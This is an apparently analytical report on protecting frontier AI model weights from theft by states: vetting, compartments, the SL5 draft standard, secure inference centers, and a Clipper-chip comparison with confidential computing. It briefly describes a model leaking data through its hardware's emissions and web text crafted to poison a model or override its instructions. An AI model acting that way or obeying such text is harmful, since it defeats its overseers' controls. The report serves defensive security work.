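| Training researcher | Can often submit approved code and get measurements back | Very high |
| Interpretability researcher | Needs the model's internal values, perhaps through a restricted tool | High |
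| Serving engineer | Can use a small test model for much of the work, but needs the real one for some faults | Medium |
| Cluster operator | May be able to reach readable weights | Low |
| Safety tester | Needs only a query interface, sometimes with weaker safeguards | Low to medium |
| Customer support | Needs only a query interface | Low |

A single clearance for all engineers would ignore differences in what they know and what they can access. A training researcher might be able to do most of the job without seeing the weights, yet know enough to save a competitor a year of work. A cluster operator might be able to copy the whole model while understanding little about how it was made. It would make more sense to vet the operator thoroughly for access to the machines and to be careful about what the researcher discloses at conferences.

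Access to readable weights could be limited to fairly few people. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness, so keeping two people present at all times takes ten. At 50 sites, that would be 500 people. Another hundred researchers and engineers might need direct access for work that no tool can yet do. Both 50 and 100 are guesses. But 600 is far below the 7,500 cleared operators one would expect based on staffing at the Pentagon's own data centers, because most operators at an AI site could work on power, cooling or networks without access to the weights.

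Many of those 600 would work for cloud companies. Amazon and its competitors already employ cleared Americans for their government regions, so some of the people a developer needs may already have had a background investigation.

### What compartments cost

If 100 researchers can all talk freely about their work, 4,950 pairs of them can compare notes. Dividing them into ten compartments of ten reduces that to 450 pairs. A spy in one compartment then learns about a tenth of the research, but about 91% of the original pairs are either forbidden to discuss their work or need permission to do so.

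Compartments prevent some conversations between engineers, and nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. Most would have been useless, and a good manager would try to put people who need each other in the same compartment. But Anthropic's compiler fault of 2025, for example, would have been harder to find if the company had divided the work cleanly. People outside a compartment can still help if someone takes the time to separate the problem from the secret information, as the compiler's engineers could help without the weights.

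Agents make compartments harder to maintain. An agent is most useful when it can search all of a company's code, but then anyone who can question it may learn about every project. Giving each agent only its user's permissions would prevent this, but the agent would have less information to work with. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models among insider threats, but their first draft contains no measures specific to such models.

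Admission to a compartment can be slow even for people with clearances. Contractors complained to NISPPAC that the process for admitting their staff to sensitive compartmented information had not improved for more than a year. Better administration can remove much of the delay. An Air Force pilot program cut the processing time by 60% to 80%, and a Pentagon official said this recovered about $100 million a year in lost productivity. Continuous vetting can also cause delays, because an unresolved alert can prevent someone from moving to a special access program.

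The loss of talent is harder to measure. The Performance Accountability Council, whose members run the clearance system, acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up government jobs because of the vetting. AI researchers have other well-paid options, and those who face monitoring, limits on foreign travel and restrictions after leaving may prefer a competitor that imposes none of these. A rule for all American developers would remove that advantage from American competitors, but not from a university or a company abroad.

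These drawbacks have to be weighed against the loss from a leak. Suppose a developer's methods are eight months ahead of a rival's, which at the historical rate means the developer needs half the computing power for the same result. If the rival gets all the methods, the lead disappears at once. If compartments slow the developer's research by 25%, the rival catches up by its own efforts in 32 months. Compartments that severe would be worthwhile only if they prevented a serious leak that would otherwise probably have happened within those 32 months. The 25% is an assumption, and most of the disagreement depends on it. Someone who thinks compartments would slow research by 5% should want them almost everywhere, because the rival would then need more than 13 years to catch up.

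People usually answer worries about speed and talent by arguing that few employees need direct access to the weights, so a developer can protect them strictly without restricting everyone else. This is largely right for the weights. Clearing a few hundred people and requiring two of them to be present for every sensitive operation would hardly slow a company of 5,300. Most foreign researchers could also keep their jobs, provided that their tools don't let them read the weights.

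The reply works much less well for methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that locking up only a few of the most valuable insights and leaving the rest in the open may not work, because the insights that transform a field are often short and easy to pass on. They also expect strict protection of know-how to interfere with daily work more than strict protection of weights does. A developer could reasonably start by clearing the people who can reach the weights, and delay the strictest compartments for methods until it has better evidence of how much they would hinder its research.

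## Two designs for data centers meant to resist a state

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues has five parts, which cover staff vetting, the network, the building, the machines and the supply chain. Together they describe a data center that might withstand a government determined to steal one particular model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) plans for the same attacker, but its design is for a center that does much less.

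### Five levels of attacker

Both designs aim for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that RAND drew up in 2024. The scale defines each level by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop. That attacker is an amateur at Level 1 and a professional who goes after easy targets at Level 2. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Level 4 covers the routine operations of the most capable states, and Level 5 covers their top-priority operations. The same intelligence agency can therefore count as a Level 4 or a Level 5 attacker, depending on how much priority it gives to stealing the weights.

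For Level 5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public. The attackers would have access that their government has built up over decades and a budget of up to $1 billion. Stealing a frontier model for that sum would be a bargain, since training one can cost more.

RAND accepted that customers' need for online access limits isolation. It also thought in 2024 that sufficient security would take far more investment than the industry was on course to make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's AI projects, cites RAND's work for the view that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years. On that view, a commercial model connected to the internet was far from Level 5.

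A later essay from IFP, a US policy institute, was written by one of the 2024 study's authors and was equally pessimistic. It found that no existing facility or plan could make full use of a frontier model while defending it against a state that had made stealing it a priority. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, another group of researchers concluded that neither the data centers nor the AI companies could prevent a state from stealing weights.

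### Who the protected model works for

The draft standard comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a technical standard and a roadmap among the project's main products. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the standard covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as changes to buildings and chips. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud services that handle information classified as Secret.

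The draft's main case is a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to get more of a model's value from using it to build the next one and less from selling it to customers. They point out that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor.

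This premise removes the hardest problem in protecting a commercial model, which is the need to connect it to the public. If the users are the company's own researchers and agents, they can work inside the protected network, and the model's answers can stay there too. The standard states that the network contains no publicly accessible systems.

The premise is plausible for a developer's newest model, given how fast Anthropic's own use of Claude has grown. But customers pay for much of the research, and a developer that kept its best model to itself for long would lose sales. Once it sells the model, copies of the weights go to commercial data centers, and the protected network secures only later models. The developer also decides which models are capable enough to need Level 5, so it could release one by judging it below the threshold.

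### The network and the enclaves

The network is air-gapped, but it can connect several of the developer's own sites, such as two distant data centers and an office in San Francisco, through encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains smaller, more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Any system that reads a protected model's weights has to run in one. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no direct network connection may join two enclaves at different sites.

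Engineers can send programs into an enclave and get results back, but the machines there run only programs that have passed tests and received a cryptographic signature. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave, so an engineer can't try one line, look at the result and try another. This would make some faults very slow to find. In an enclave, each attempt to catch Anthropic's elusive compiler fault of 2025 would have needed its own tested and signed program.

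Elsewhere on the network, the rules are looser and researchers can run code that nobody has fully reviewed. The draft also puts experiments by AI models there. A protected model inside the enclave designs an experiment, and a confined machine outside runs it, so unreviewed code written by the model stays away from the weights.

The final protection is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if an attacker controls the software inside undetected. Thiergart and colleagues want each developer to choose a limit that makes stealing its model unacceptably slow, given the model's size. They list the right thresholds as an open question.

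Suppose a developer wants the theft of a two-terabyte model to take at least a year. The limit on outgoing data would be about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 16,000 tokens at 4 bytes each. That is enough for about 300 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. Many models generate long notes before they answer, and the draft suggests deleting these inside the enclave so they don't count toward the limit. If the notes made up nine-tenths of the text, the same limit would allow about 3,000 simultaneous answers.

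This works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, as the draft acknowledges. Automated research might not always meet that condition. A model that wrote a trillion tokens of training text for its successor would produce about four terabytes, twice its own size. The developer would have to keep that text inside the enclave and train the successor there.

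### Training at more than one site

Anything too large for the limit has to leave the enclave on an encrypted drive. A courier carrying one two-terabyte drive a day moves as much data as a steady connection of 185 megabits a second. But the wait between deliveries is a problem, because chips in ordinary training have to combine their results after every step. If a run had 100,000 steps over 90 days and the sites exchanged drives once a day, each site would take about 1,100 steps before receiving the others' results.

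Thiergart and colleagues admit that the rule may make training across several sites infeasible. They speculate that daily deliveries might still work for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Each site could produce attempts on its own for much of the day, so it might lose less by waiting for deliveries. They also ask whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If someone can, the developer might need fewer couriers.

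Without an answer, the safest plan is to put a whole training run on one campus, because fewer sites are easier to guard. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, keeping weights at a few sites could also let another country check how a model is being used, since it would know where all the copies were.

But a single campus is also a better target. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) says frontier training centers hold an unprecedented concentration of value in their buildings and data. An attacker who can't steal the weights might sabotage the site to stop the work. According to a report described by TIME, China would probably then delay shipments of the parts needed for repairs. The SL5 draft includes both availability and secrecy among its goals, but restricting each enclave to one site makes availability harder to achieve.

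### Walls and emissions

The draft calls any room with network access to protected information a Red Zone, and the developer has to build it to the relevant parts of the government's SCIF rules. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that blocks sound, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Each entrance must have two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. After an alarm, guards must arrive within five minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

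The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing in Red Zones. A research team split between two cities could not discuss a protected model by video and would need another approved way to talk.

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio signals and causes small changes in its power supply, and a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes use these to work out what the equipment is processing. Governments use the code name TEMPEST for the countermeasures. The draft requires radio shielding around each Red Zone and separately conditioned power. Inside the enclaves, the racks that process protected models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, letting through at most one ten-billionth of their power. The shielded racks also guard against the model itself, since an advanced model might learn to send messages out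 by varying its hardware's emissions.

Some requirements go beyond those for an ordinary SCIF. For example, cables carrying an enclave's traffic out of a Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduits even if the traffic is encrypted, whereas the usual rule applies only to unencrypted traffic.

All this is familiar work in an office for twenty analysts. A data center that uses hundreds of megawatts needs much larger cooling pipes and power lines, and every one that passes through the wall has to leave the barrier intact. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much of the power and cooling separate Red Zones may share, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They say Level 5 may need updated SCIF rules, with additions for AI data centers.

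They also doubt that a company's approval of its own building means as much as a government's. An official standard would help. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the July draft by Guo and Tomlinson carries out the administration's plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. But the draft's recommendations are basic so far.

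### The chips and what comes in

In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the accelerators and can read their memory, so a thief who takes over the server can reach the weights. The SL5 draft calls for an accelerator that protects its own data. The accelerator would receive encrypted data, decrypt it only inside the chip, block the main processor from reading it, and encrypt the results before passing them on. Links between accelerators would be encrypted too. The chip would check the signature on every program and resist attempts to open it, perhaps by erasing its contents.

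Signatures alone aren't enough, because a thief could misuse approved programs. Suppose one program copies a row of numbers, another adds rows together, and a third sends a result to the user. Each is harmless and properly signed. A compromised server might still run them in an order that sends out the weights one row at a time. To prevent this, the draft suggests that the chip could accept programs only in an approved sequence, or that engineers could combine small operations into a few large ones and verify that no arrangement of them leaks the weights.

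Existing chips don't meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the main processor, and commercial designs generally aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Confidential computing meets some of the draft's requirements, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that its makers did not design it to withstand long attacks by the most capable adversaries. The agenda proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computing inside and accept only a few simple commands. If it could be built, security would depend less on the facility. It is still only a proposal, and chip makers need to know about such features years before they finish a design.

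A state could also tamper with equipment before it arrives. The draft calls for inspections, which can include X-rays, and for more than one supplier where possible. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* suggests that the Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage the use of Chinese components.

Data from outside gets similar treatment, because a web page might contain text that an attacker wrote to corrupt a model during training or make it ignore its instructions. All outside data has to wait in a separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review some or all of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no available screening is good enough against skilled attackers and call for more research.

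The queue might be tolerable for research inside the company, but in a public service every customer's question is outside data. ChatGPT's users might send 20,000 questions a second. If software flagged one in a thousand, it would send 20 a second to human reviewers, or about 1.7 million a day. The draft allows reviewers to check a sample, but the other flagged questions would have to wait or go unanswered.

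### A center that only answers requests

A secure inference data center, or SIDC, is simpler because it only answers requests with a finished model and doesn't train one. RAND's design divides the center into strictly separated partitions connected by data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. Engineers use formal methods for the most critical parts, proving mathematically that a circuit or program follows its specification for every possible input instead of testing only some inputs.

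Proofs of this kind are practical only for small, simple systems, so RAND wants as few features as possible, each built for its purpose, at every level from the overall concept to the circuits.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), by Comer of RAND and Young, a consultant, addresses a very similar problem. Comer and Young began with the losses they had to prevent, listed the steps an AI data center performs, and removed every step and feature it could do without. Their design has fixed software, no ordinary networking, custom equipment, few people on site, strict limits on what anyone can bring in, and a service that can tolerate delays and interruptions. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data center brings only limited improvement.

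That is a fair criticism of the SL5 draft, which adds requirements to a general catalog of federal security controls. But the SL5 network has to support researchers, who need to change their software. Comer and Young could remove so much because their center had a narrower purpose.

RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so the exact path of a request isn't fixed. In a simple version with these parts, an analyst might ask whether two reports describe the same ship:

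1. A terminal on the analyst's network turns the question into a message of a fixed format, with plain text and a maximum length.
2. The message passes through an inbound diode. In a common type, one end has a light source and the other only a light sensor, so the receiving side has no means of replying. It can't even ask for a damaged message again, so the terminal sends extra data from which the receiver can repair errors.
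3. In the first partition, a small program checks the format and discards anything irregular. A proof shows that no message, however odd, can make this program do something else. The partition doesn't hold the weights.
4. The message crosses another one-way link to the partition with the model, which writes an answer.
5. The answer goes to an output partition, which checks its format and length, and confirms that it matches a question. It then leaves through an outbound diode.

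An attacker on the analyst's network could send questions but couldn't log in to the machine with the weights. Most break-ins rely on sending something, watching how the system reacts and trying again. Here the attacker would see only answers in the approved format.

However, malicious code that got into the model's partition before the center opened could still disguise weights as answers and send them out through the outbound diode. The proofs cover the parts around the model, and nobody can yet prove how a large model will behave. Such a center would also need a strict limit on its output.

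### Who could use it

RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. It acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses.

Limited connectivity is a nuisance for many commercial customers. An agent that repairs a program has to open files, run tests and read the results, perhaps hundreds of times, and every exchange would cross the diodes twice. The model also couldn't search the web. These limits matter less to an intelligence analyst, who can often put all the relevant reports into one question and wait a minute for the answer.

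Fixed software keeps the proofs valid, since engineers may have to prove a program again after changing it. Restricted physical access keeps out spies but also makes repairs harder. If a center had 10,000 accelerators and 5% failed each year, about ten would fail every week. The operators could install spares from the start and leave the broken accelerators in place. An agency might accept idle chips more readily than a company trying to earn money from every one.

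IFP describes one kind of emergency, in which a developer finishes training a model and only then discovers that it needs much stronger protection. A small secure center could hold the model while people decided what to do with it. A pilot would show which of these restrictions cause the most trouble before anyone built at full scale.

### A new model every month

Monthly updates are possible under both designs. On the SL5 network, the developer trains the new model in an enclave and can start using it there without moving the file. Staff would have to carry an encrypted drive to any other enclave that needed the model. With five such sites and a monthly release, that means perhaps 60 deliveries a year. Signing and testing the new serving software would probably take more effort than the deliveries.

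A secure inference center could also receive a drive each month. A new model that did the same calculations with different weights might run on the existing software. But developers often change a model's architecture to make it faster or more capable. If the new model needed different calculations, engineers would have to rewrite the program and repeat at least some of the proofs, and changing custom circuits would take much longer. The center could skip some releases. Its users would then have an older model, as the scientists at Los Alamos apparently did, but it would run on verified software.

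| | SL5 draft standard | Secure inference data center |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Development, training and internal use | Answering requests with a finished model |
| Connections | Encrypted links between the developer's own sites | One-way links |
| Software | Can change after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Monthly update | Possible, with drives for other sites | Possible if the new model runs on the same software |
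| Users | The developer's staff and agents | Agencies, emergency users and pilots |
| Readiness | 2028 or 2029 | Buildable now, according to RAND, after design and prototyping |

Serving millions of people is much harder than sending a monthly update, but an inference center with the same output limit as the enclave, 63 kilobytes a second, could serve 10,000 vetted users. If each received 20 two-kilobyte answers a day, their traffic would average less than 5 kilobytes a second, and the center could handle even ten times that. It could therefore serve a community as large as the one with access to the isolated GPT-4 of 2024, while making the weights very hard to steal.

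ChatGPT's users would need about 40 megabytes a second, on the earlier guess of ten answers a week each, which is the combined allowance of roughly 630 such centers. A developer could raise the limit, but then theft would take less time. If the developer built all 630 instead, an attacker who controlled every one could still get the whole file out in about 14 hours. The developer would also have to guard hundreds of buildings, and someone could carry the weights out of any one of them on a drive.

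The two designs might work together. A developer could train its strongest model on the SL5 network, offer it to a few thousand vetted users through secure inference centers, and sell weaker models to the public from ordinary data centers. This would protect the strongest model's weights only if the public models had different weights, whereas Mythos and Fable share the same ones.

### Cost and pace

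An obvious objection is that such centers would cost too much and take too long to build. IFP expects full-scale Level 5 centers to require tens of billions of dollars. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a hypothetical ordinary 100-megawatt data center in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime. If SCIF construction and approval delayed a one-gigawatt campus by a year, and the loss rose in proportion to capacity, it would exceed $5 billion.

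A company that paid this cost alone would fall behind its competitors. IFP makes the same point and adds that companies bear only a fraction of the harm if an enemy steals or tampers with their models. It therefore wants the government to own the full-scale centers and run them with private partners, much like the national laboratories. Money is less of an obstacle at that level, since even $30 billion would be about 4% of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

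IFP and the Task Force give nearly the same advice, to prepare now and decide later. A government could pay for better chips, verified software and small pilot centers without requiring anyone to use them. Research would continue at its usual speed until a model became important enough to protect. RAND goes further, saying companies or agencies could build secure inference centers today with proven technology.

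The claim that such security is possible "today" is hard to reconcile with the 2024 view that it could take many years. The most likely explanation is that the new design avoids the slowest problems. A center that runs only a fixed set of programs behind one-way links depends less on accelerators that can defend themselves, which don't exist yet. Diodes and formal proofs do exist, but combining them around a frontier model is a separate problem. Until someone has built a prototype and a skilled team has attacked it, "today" is best read as describing the components rather than the whole system.

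Preparing early is sensible, but it answers only part of the objection about pace. It avoids the delay of building in a hurry, but work still slows once the rules apply, because engineers can no longer experiment beside the weights and every program in the enclave needs a signature. The Task Force's six months for switching to Level 5 is also a long time in an industry with monthly releases, so a developer would have to decide to switch well before it had trained the model it wanted to protect.

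## The Clipper chip and encrypted model weights

In 1993 the US government tried to sell the public the Clipper chip, which contained a secret cipher (a method of scrambling data with a key) that buyers could use but not read. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the cipher, called Skipjack, and classified it Secret, with a ban on showing it to foreign nationals. The chip's makers built it to prevent anyone from finding out how the cipher worked. AI developers now hope to protect model weights in much the same way, so that another company's machines can run a model that nobody at that company can copy.

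### A cipher sealed in a chip

The Clipper chip was a response to a telephone encryption device that AT&T announced in 1992. The device used DES, the government's published standard cipher, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that police could still wiretap. AT&T adopted the new system, and in return the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of the devices.

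The system relied on key escrow, in which the government keeps a copy of the key. Each Clipper chip contained the Skipjack algorithm, classified control software, a serial number, a key of its own and a "family key" common to all the chips. Two agencies would each hold one component of the chip's own key, so neither could use it alone. For each call, the two devices agreed on a new session key. Before the conversation started, the chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which contained the session key encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could decrypt the LEAF with the family key, read the serial number, and ask the two agencies for their components. They could then recover the session key and listen to the call.

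Skipjack had to stay secret for this to work. Someone who knew the cipher could have built a device that worked with Clipper phones but sent no usable LEAF, which would have given criminals the NSA's encryption without the wiretap. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) says that Skipjack also used techniques from the ciphers that protect classified information. The NSA did not want to reveal those techniques.

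The Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, adopted the system in February 1994 for unclassified federal communications. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) made use voluntary but required manufacturers to put the cipher in electronic devices highly resistant to reverse engineering. Software didn't qualify because it is too easy to change. NIST reported an estimate that specialized laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to reverse-engineer one version of the chip.

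Buyers of the Clipper chip didn't have to follow the rules for classified material that applied at the factory. They didn't need secure premises or employees with security clearances, both of which the company that designed the chip had. US companies and citizens working abroad could take the chips with them under an export license, although foreigners weren't allowed to see the cipher.

### What five outsiders could check

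Buyers who couldn't read the cipher had only the NSA's word that it was strong. The White House promised to let respected outsiders study the design and publish their findings, and five experts accepted NIST's invitation. In June 1993 they spent three days with Skipjack's designer and the NSA's evaluators. They then ran their own tests and published their report on July 28.

The reviewers found no shortcut for breaking Skipjack. An attacker would have to try every key, and Skipjack, with its 80-bit keys, has about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. If the price of computing power halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years for an attack on Skipjack to cost what an attack on DES cost in 1993.

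The reviewers also concluded that Skipjack's strength didn't depend on secrecy, since their analysis had assumed an attacker who knew the design. If the design leaked, people's calls would stay private, but the police would lose their guaranteed access and the leak would expose some of the NSA's techniques.

A skeptic could reasonably have wanted more than the review by Brickell and colleagues. The reviewers admitted that they had no time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale. They mostly examined the agency's own work, ran some of their tests on its computers, and had help from its staff. One reviewer was also working on AT&T's use of the chip.

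### The flaw in the access field

The NSA later gave Blaze samples of a plug-in computer card that used the same escrow system. He wanted to know how the chips made sure that every message went out with a LEAF. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a LEAF that passed its validity check. But it didn't have the sending chip's own key, so it couldn't check whether the encrypted session key in the LEAF was genuine. It could only verify a checksum, a short number calculated partly from the session key.

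The 128-bit LEAF held a 32-bit serial number, an 80-bit encrypted session key and a 16-bit checksum. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 would pass as a valid LEAF. A user could have his own chip test random strings until it accepted one, then send that string with his message. The recipient's chip would decrypt the message normally, but police who opened the LEAF would find nothing useful. Blaze's *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) made the weakness public, and The New York Times reported it on the front page.

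Blaze used only the commands that the card offered to any programmer. He didn't break Skipjack, open a chip, or know how the cipher worked.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, pointed out that Blaze's method didn't let anyone listen to other people's calls. It quoted Blaze's remark that a 28-minute search was too long to wait at the start of a phone call. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the search to about three and a half years, but the LEAF had no room for one. NIST added that government researchers had known a determined user could nullify the access feature, and that such a user could more easily buy a device without escrow or encrypt a message twice.

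That defense was fair for telephones but weaker for email, since a sender can wait half an hour. NIST was also admitting that the sealed chip had never guaranteed police access, even though officials had kept the cipher secret to preserve that access.

### Why Clipper failed and Skipjack came out

Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw he found. The government would have had to guard a growing database of everyone's keys, which any spy would want. Clipper also required special hardware at a time when ordinary computers could increasingly encrypt data in software at almost no extra cost. AT&T's device sold for more than $1,000, and a private conversation required two. No other company brought out a full product.

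NIST received comments from 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals, and nearly all of them opposed the standard. More than 200 objected to the secret algorithm, and some of those said that nobody could evaluate a cipher they weren't allowed to see. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, had collected 225 of the comments, so the comments are a poor measure of public opinion, and the sales are better evidence of it.

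By the end of the decade, the government had relaxed its export rules so that companies could sell strong encryption abroad without a special license. It declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998. Blaze says this happened after officials had abandoned Clipper, but he doesn't give an official reason. The timing suggests that the government no longer needed to prevent devices without a LEAF, because it had stopped trying to make people send LEAFs. The NSA still had design techniques to protect, but it presumably decided that they no longer justified keeping Skipjack secret.

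Cryptographers outside the United States could now examine the cipher. *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998), published the day after the release, reported what five researchers at Israeli institutions had found in several hours. After a week, the main result in their *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998) was an attack on an altered version of the cipher. A week is a short test, but the result fits the 1993 reviewers' conclusion that Skipjack would remain strong once people knew its design.

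### Running weights that the operator can't read

The modern counterpart of the sealed chip is confidential computing. It uses a protected area called an enclave, whose memory even the machine's own operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a developer could use enclaves to run a model on a cloud company's machines. Pattern Labs, a security company, has since renamed itself Irregular. The process works roughly like this:

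1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. A machine at the cloud company starts a loading program inside an enclave. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of that program and the software beneath it, and signs a statement of what is running. The statement includes a temporary public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this enclave can open.
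3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights. In the strictest version this happens only inside the accelerator, and the main processor passes along data that it can't read. In another version, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator.
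5. The customer's question arrives encrypted, and the enclave decrypts it and runs the model. It encrypts the answer before sending it out, so the customer can read it but the cloud company can't.

The developer can publish the loading program because it contains no secrets. Outsiders can then read the code, build it themselves, and check that they get the same fingerprint, though they still can't inspect the weights. Clipper's designers classified even the control software, so buyers had to trust both the secret and the mechanism protecting it.

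This design handles frequent model releases fairly well. One loading program can serve many models, so a developer could encrypt each new release with a new key and leave the program alone. However, serving software tends to change more often than the models do, and each change to the software inside the enclave produces a new fingerprint. Someone must approve the new fingerprint and withdraw approval from the old one. Otherwise an attacker could run the old version and reach the weights through a flaw that the developer has already fixed.

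### The key becomes the target

A developer who encrypts the weights also has to protect the key, which is typically only 32 bytes long. An egress limit that would delay the theft of a two-terabyte file for months would hardly delay the theft of the key. The thief would also need the encrypted file, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect developers to keep that in less secure storage.

For example, an intruder who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon could find the encrypted file, edit the key service's rules to give himself permission, and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. Running the key service inside the enclave would prevent this but is harder to build. RAND's Security Levels 4 and 5 effectively require it.

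For especially risky models, the developer could keep the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. That would suit a small deployment that rarely restarts, but a large public deployment starts new copies of the model too often for the key service to stay offline for long.

A thief could also keep the encrypted file until someone steals the key or finds a way to break the encryption. A commercial rival would gain little from a model several years out of date, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon when it was new could still do so later.

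### What current accelerators leave open

Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor with confidential computing, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also have it. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* reported that Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to their commercial services. A month earlier, Jain and colleagues wrote that most inference still ran without it, and estimated the added delay at about 10% to 20%. If capacity fell in proportion, a service running 5,000 copies of a model would need another 500 to 1,000 to handle the same load.

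The largest gap is physical attack. Confidential mode leaves the weights unencrypted in the accelerator's memory, so someone who attaches instruments to that memory can bypass the access controls and read the weights. An attacker might also have tampered with the equipment before it arrived, or know of a flaw in the enclave's hardware.

Physical access to a machine can be enough to take a whole model. In one published attack, researchers reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between the main processor and the accelerator. Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts that traffic, so the attack shows the risk to machines that run without it. The protection has to cover every machine and chip that handles the model, which for Claude means all three kinds of chip it runs on.

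Jain and colleagues propose scattering the weights around the accelerator's memory so that a thief couldn't make sense of a raw copy. They aim to make theft harder, but accept that an attacker who takes over the serving machine's operating system could still reassemble the weights.

Hardware that leaves the data center is harder to defend. *Tessera* (2026) is a research design for accelerators in devices outside data centers. Its threat model excludes attackers who work out a chip's secrets by measuring its power use or electromagnetic emissions. Like Clipper's buyers, the owner of such a device has plenty of time to try this in private.

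### Secure weight modules

The secure weight module proposed in *AI Security Priorities* would close some of these gaps by doing much less than an ordinary accelerator. It would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions, so an intruder couldn't load a program to copy the weights. The weights would be in write-once storage, separate from the memory for questions and answers. Only fixed pathways would connect the two, and none could carry weights into that memory. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations.

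Banks and governments already keep cryptographic keys in tamper-resistant modules. These contain fairly simple chips, whereas a secure module for model weights would need to enclose something close to a full graphics processor. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates from leading firms that protection against tampering by a state would take 18 months to four years to develop. It estimates that the complete module is several years from production and suggests a target of less than 10% loss of speed.

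A practical design for write-once storage would presumably let the operator erase a module's old weights and load new ones, with a fresh check that the module is genuine. If each module could hold only one model in its lifetime, every monthly release would take half a million new modules, for 5,000 copies on a hundred modules each.

More than 20 leaders and experts helped set the agenda's priorities, ranking confidential computing fourth in importance and the module eighth. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, but their disclosed interests mostly concern other recommendations, such as audits and simulated attacks.

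### Sealing a cipher and sealing a model

| | Skipjack in a Clipper chip | Weights in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the secret | A short list of operations, repeated 32 times | About two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights |
| Complete copy | In every chip | Across a group of tens of chips |
| Who has the hardware | The buyer | The developer or a cloud company |
| Time before replacement | Years | Often months |
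| After a leak | Calls stay private, but users can avoid wiretaps | The thief has the whole model |

Several of these differences make weights easier to seal than Skipjack was. Anyone who could read out one Clipper chip had the whole algorithm and could publish it on a few pages. Stealing a whole model requires reading the memory of an entire group of accelerators undetected. Those accelerators are in guarded buildings, while a Clipper owner could take the chip apart at home.

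One to four years of protection would outlast the commercial life of most models, though it was too short for a cipher that the government wanted people to use for much longer. Keys and loading programs are also easy to replace, whereas fixing the 16-bit checksum would probably have required new hardware, because it was part of every Clipper chip already sold.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes an option closer to Clipper, in which a manufacturer builds the weights permanently into a chip's transistors. There would then be no weight file for a thief to copy. This might suit a small model that stays useful for years, but Anthropic releases models so often that the chips would be out of date before they reached the data center.

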